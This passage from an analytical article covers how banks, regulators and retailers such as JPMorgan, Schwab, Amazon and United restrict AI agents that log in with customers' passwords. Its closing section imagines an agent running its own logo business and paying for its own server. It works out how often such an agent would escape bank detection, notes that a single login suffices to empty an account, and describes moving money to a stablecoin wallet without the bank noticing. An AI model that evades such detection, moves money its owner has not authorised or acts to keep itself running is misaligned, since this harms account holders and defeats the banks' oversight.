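Sacks also considers full access with a customer's password a different category of risk, and read-only access a sensible interim step. He and the banks agree on both points and differ mainly on how soon an agent should be able to pay a bill through a proper connection.

Whether banks are protecting customers or their own margins depends on the restriction. Banks objected to shared passwords before agents threatened their deposits. In January 2020, The Points Guy's *Chase tightens customer data security on third party sites* described plans to stop financial apps from logging in with passwords and give them tokens instead. Those apps mostly read balances, so they threatened deposits far less than an agent that can move money.

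The lack of a way for agents to make payments is more suspicious. JPMorgan has set no timetable for one, and it has tried to charge companies such as Plaid for customers' data. It is also testing Smart Cash, a tool that predicts how much cash a customer will need and moves the rest to where it earns more. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026) says the money would go into brokerage products. JPMorgan evidently thinks software can move customers' money safely if JPMorgan runs it. That may be true, since the bank can test and monitor its own tool, but running the tool also lets it keep the customer and earn something on the investments.

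Security therefore seems a sufficient reason to refuse shared passwords. The banks' interest in deposits probably affects how quickly they build an alternative.

### Plans for approved agents

Several organisations are working on such an alternative. Meta is developing Poppy, a protocol that would notify a company when a personal agent is acting for a customer. This would help banks recognise honest agents, but they would still have to decide what those agents may do.

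Schwab plans to let outside agents retrieve balances and do research through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI to other software. The standard doesn't prevent agents from making payments, so Schwab will have to withhold permission to make them.

American regulators have so far left most of this to the banks. The Paypers reports that regulators privately welcomed the restrictions and think the law may need to be clearer about how a customer authorises software to make payments. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that would have required banks to share data, free of charge, with third parties that a customer had authorised. A court blocked its enforcement, and the bureau sent a revised proposal for White House review in August 2026. It is still undecided whether banks may charge for access and who counts as a customer's representative.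 If an agent's developer qualifies, banks may find it harder to refuse read-only access, though a right to data would not by itself let the agent make payments.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, plans a "Know Your Agent" protocol so that agents can eventually make secure transactions. For now, the bank's head has urged people not to give agents their account details. The Business Times says banks currently can't see who an agent is or what its owner has told it to do. An agent acting for itself would have difficulty satisfying a bank on the second point, because it has no owner's instructions to show.

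### Blocks by online retailers

Companies outside banking have made similar choices. Amazon blocks Muse and has sent legal demands to the AI company Perplexity over its browser agent, Comet. It points customers towards its own Alexa shopping assistant. Kohl's, an American department store chain, has blocked outside agents. Before the Christmas season, United Airlines stopped unauthorised agents from booking flights.

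Target, another large retailer, accepts agents but treats whatever they buy as authorised by the customer, an approach similar to Wells Fargo's. Agents pose less risk to a shop than to a bank, because the shop still makes a sale when an agent buys something the customer didn't want, and the customer can often return it. But an agent that goes straight to the cheapest product bypasses the advertisements, which may be one reason Amazon prefers its own.

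These blocks are more of a nuisance than a barrier for an agent with money to spend. It can buy household goods such as toasters elsewhere, and it doesn't need them to keep running.

### An agent acting for itself

The October restrictions are indirect evidence about such an agent, because they apply to programs using a customer's account. They don't affect an agent that connects through a service such as Meow, and they don't change the identity rules for opening an account.

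The shutouts show that an agent's access to a bank account is a permission, which the bank can withdraw even if the customer objects. Suppose a programmer has an agent that sells logos, and he lets it log in to his personal account with his password. The agent has saved $4,000 there and pays $3 a day for its server. If the bank blocks the agent, the $4,000 stays in the account and still belongs to the programmer, who can spend it as he likes. But the server will go unpaid unless he pays for it himself or gives the agent another way to pay.

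A bank that rarely detects agents can still shut out most of those that log in often. Suppose it recognises an agent in 1% of logins and permanently blocks it when it does. An agent that logs in daily has about a 3% chance of keeping its access for a year, while one that logs in weekly has a 59% chance. The 1% rate is invented, and real detection would probably improve as the bank saw more of the same agent. An agent that only wants to empty the account needs one login, so it succeeds 99% of the time unless another check stops the payment.

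Weak detection is therefore more useful for a single theft than for running a business. An agent could depend less on the bank by moving its earnings to a stablecoin wallet as they arrived, but under the October rules the programmer would have to make each transfer, unless the bank failed to notice that the agent was making it.
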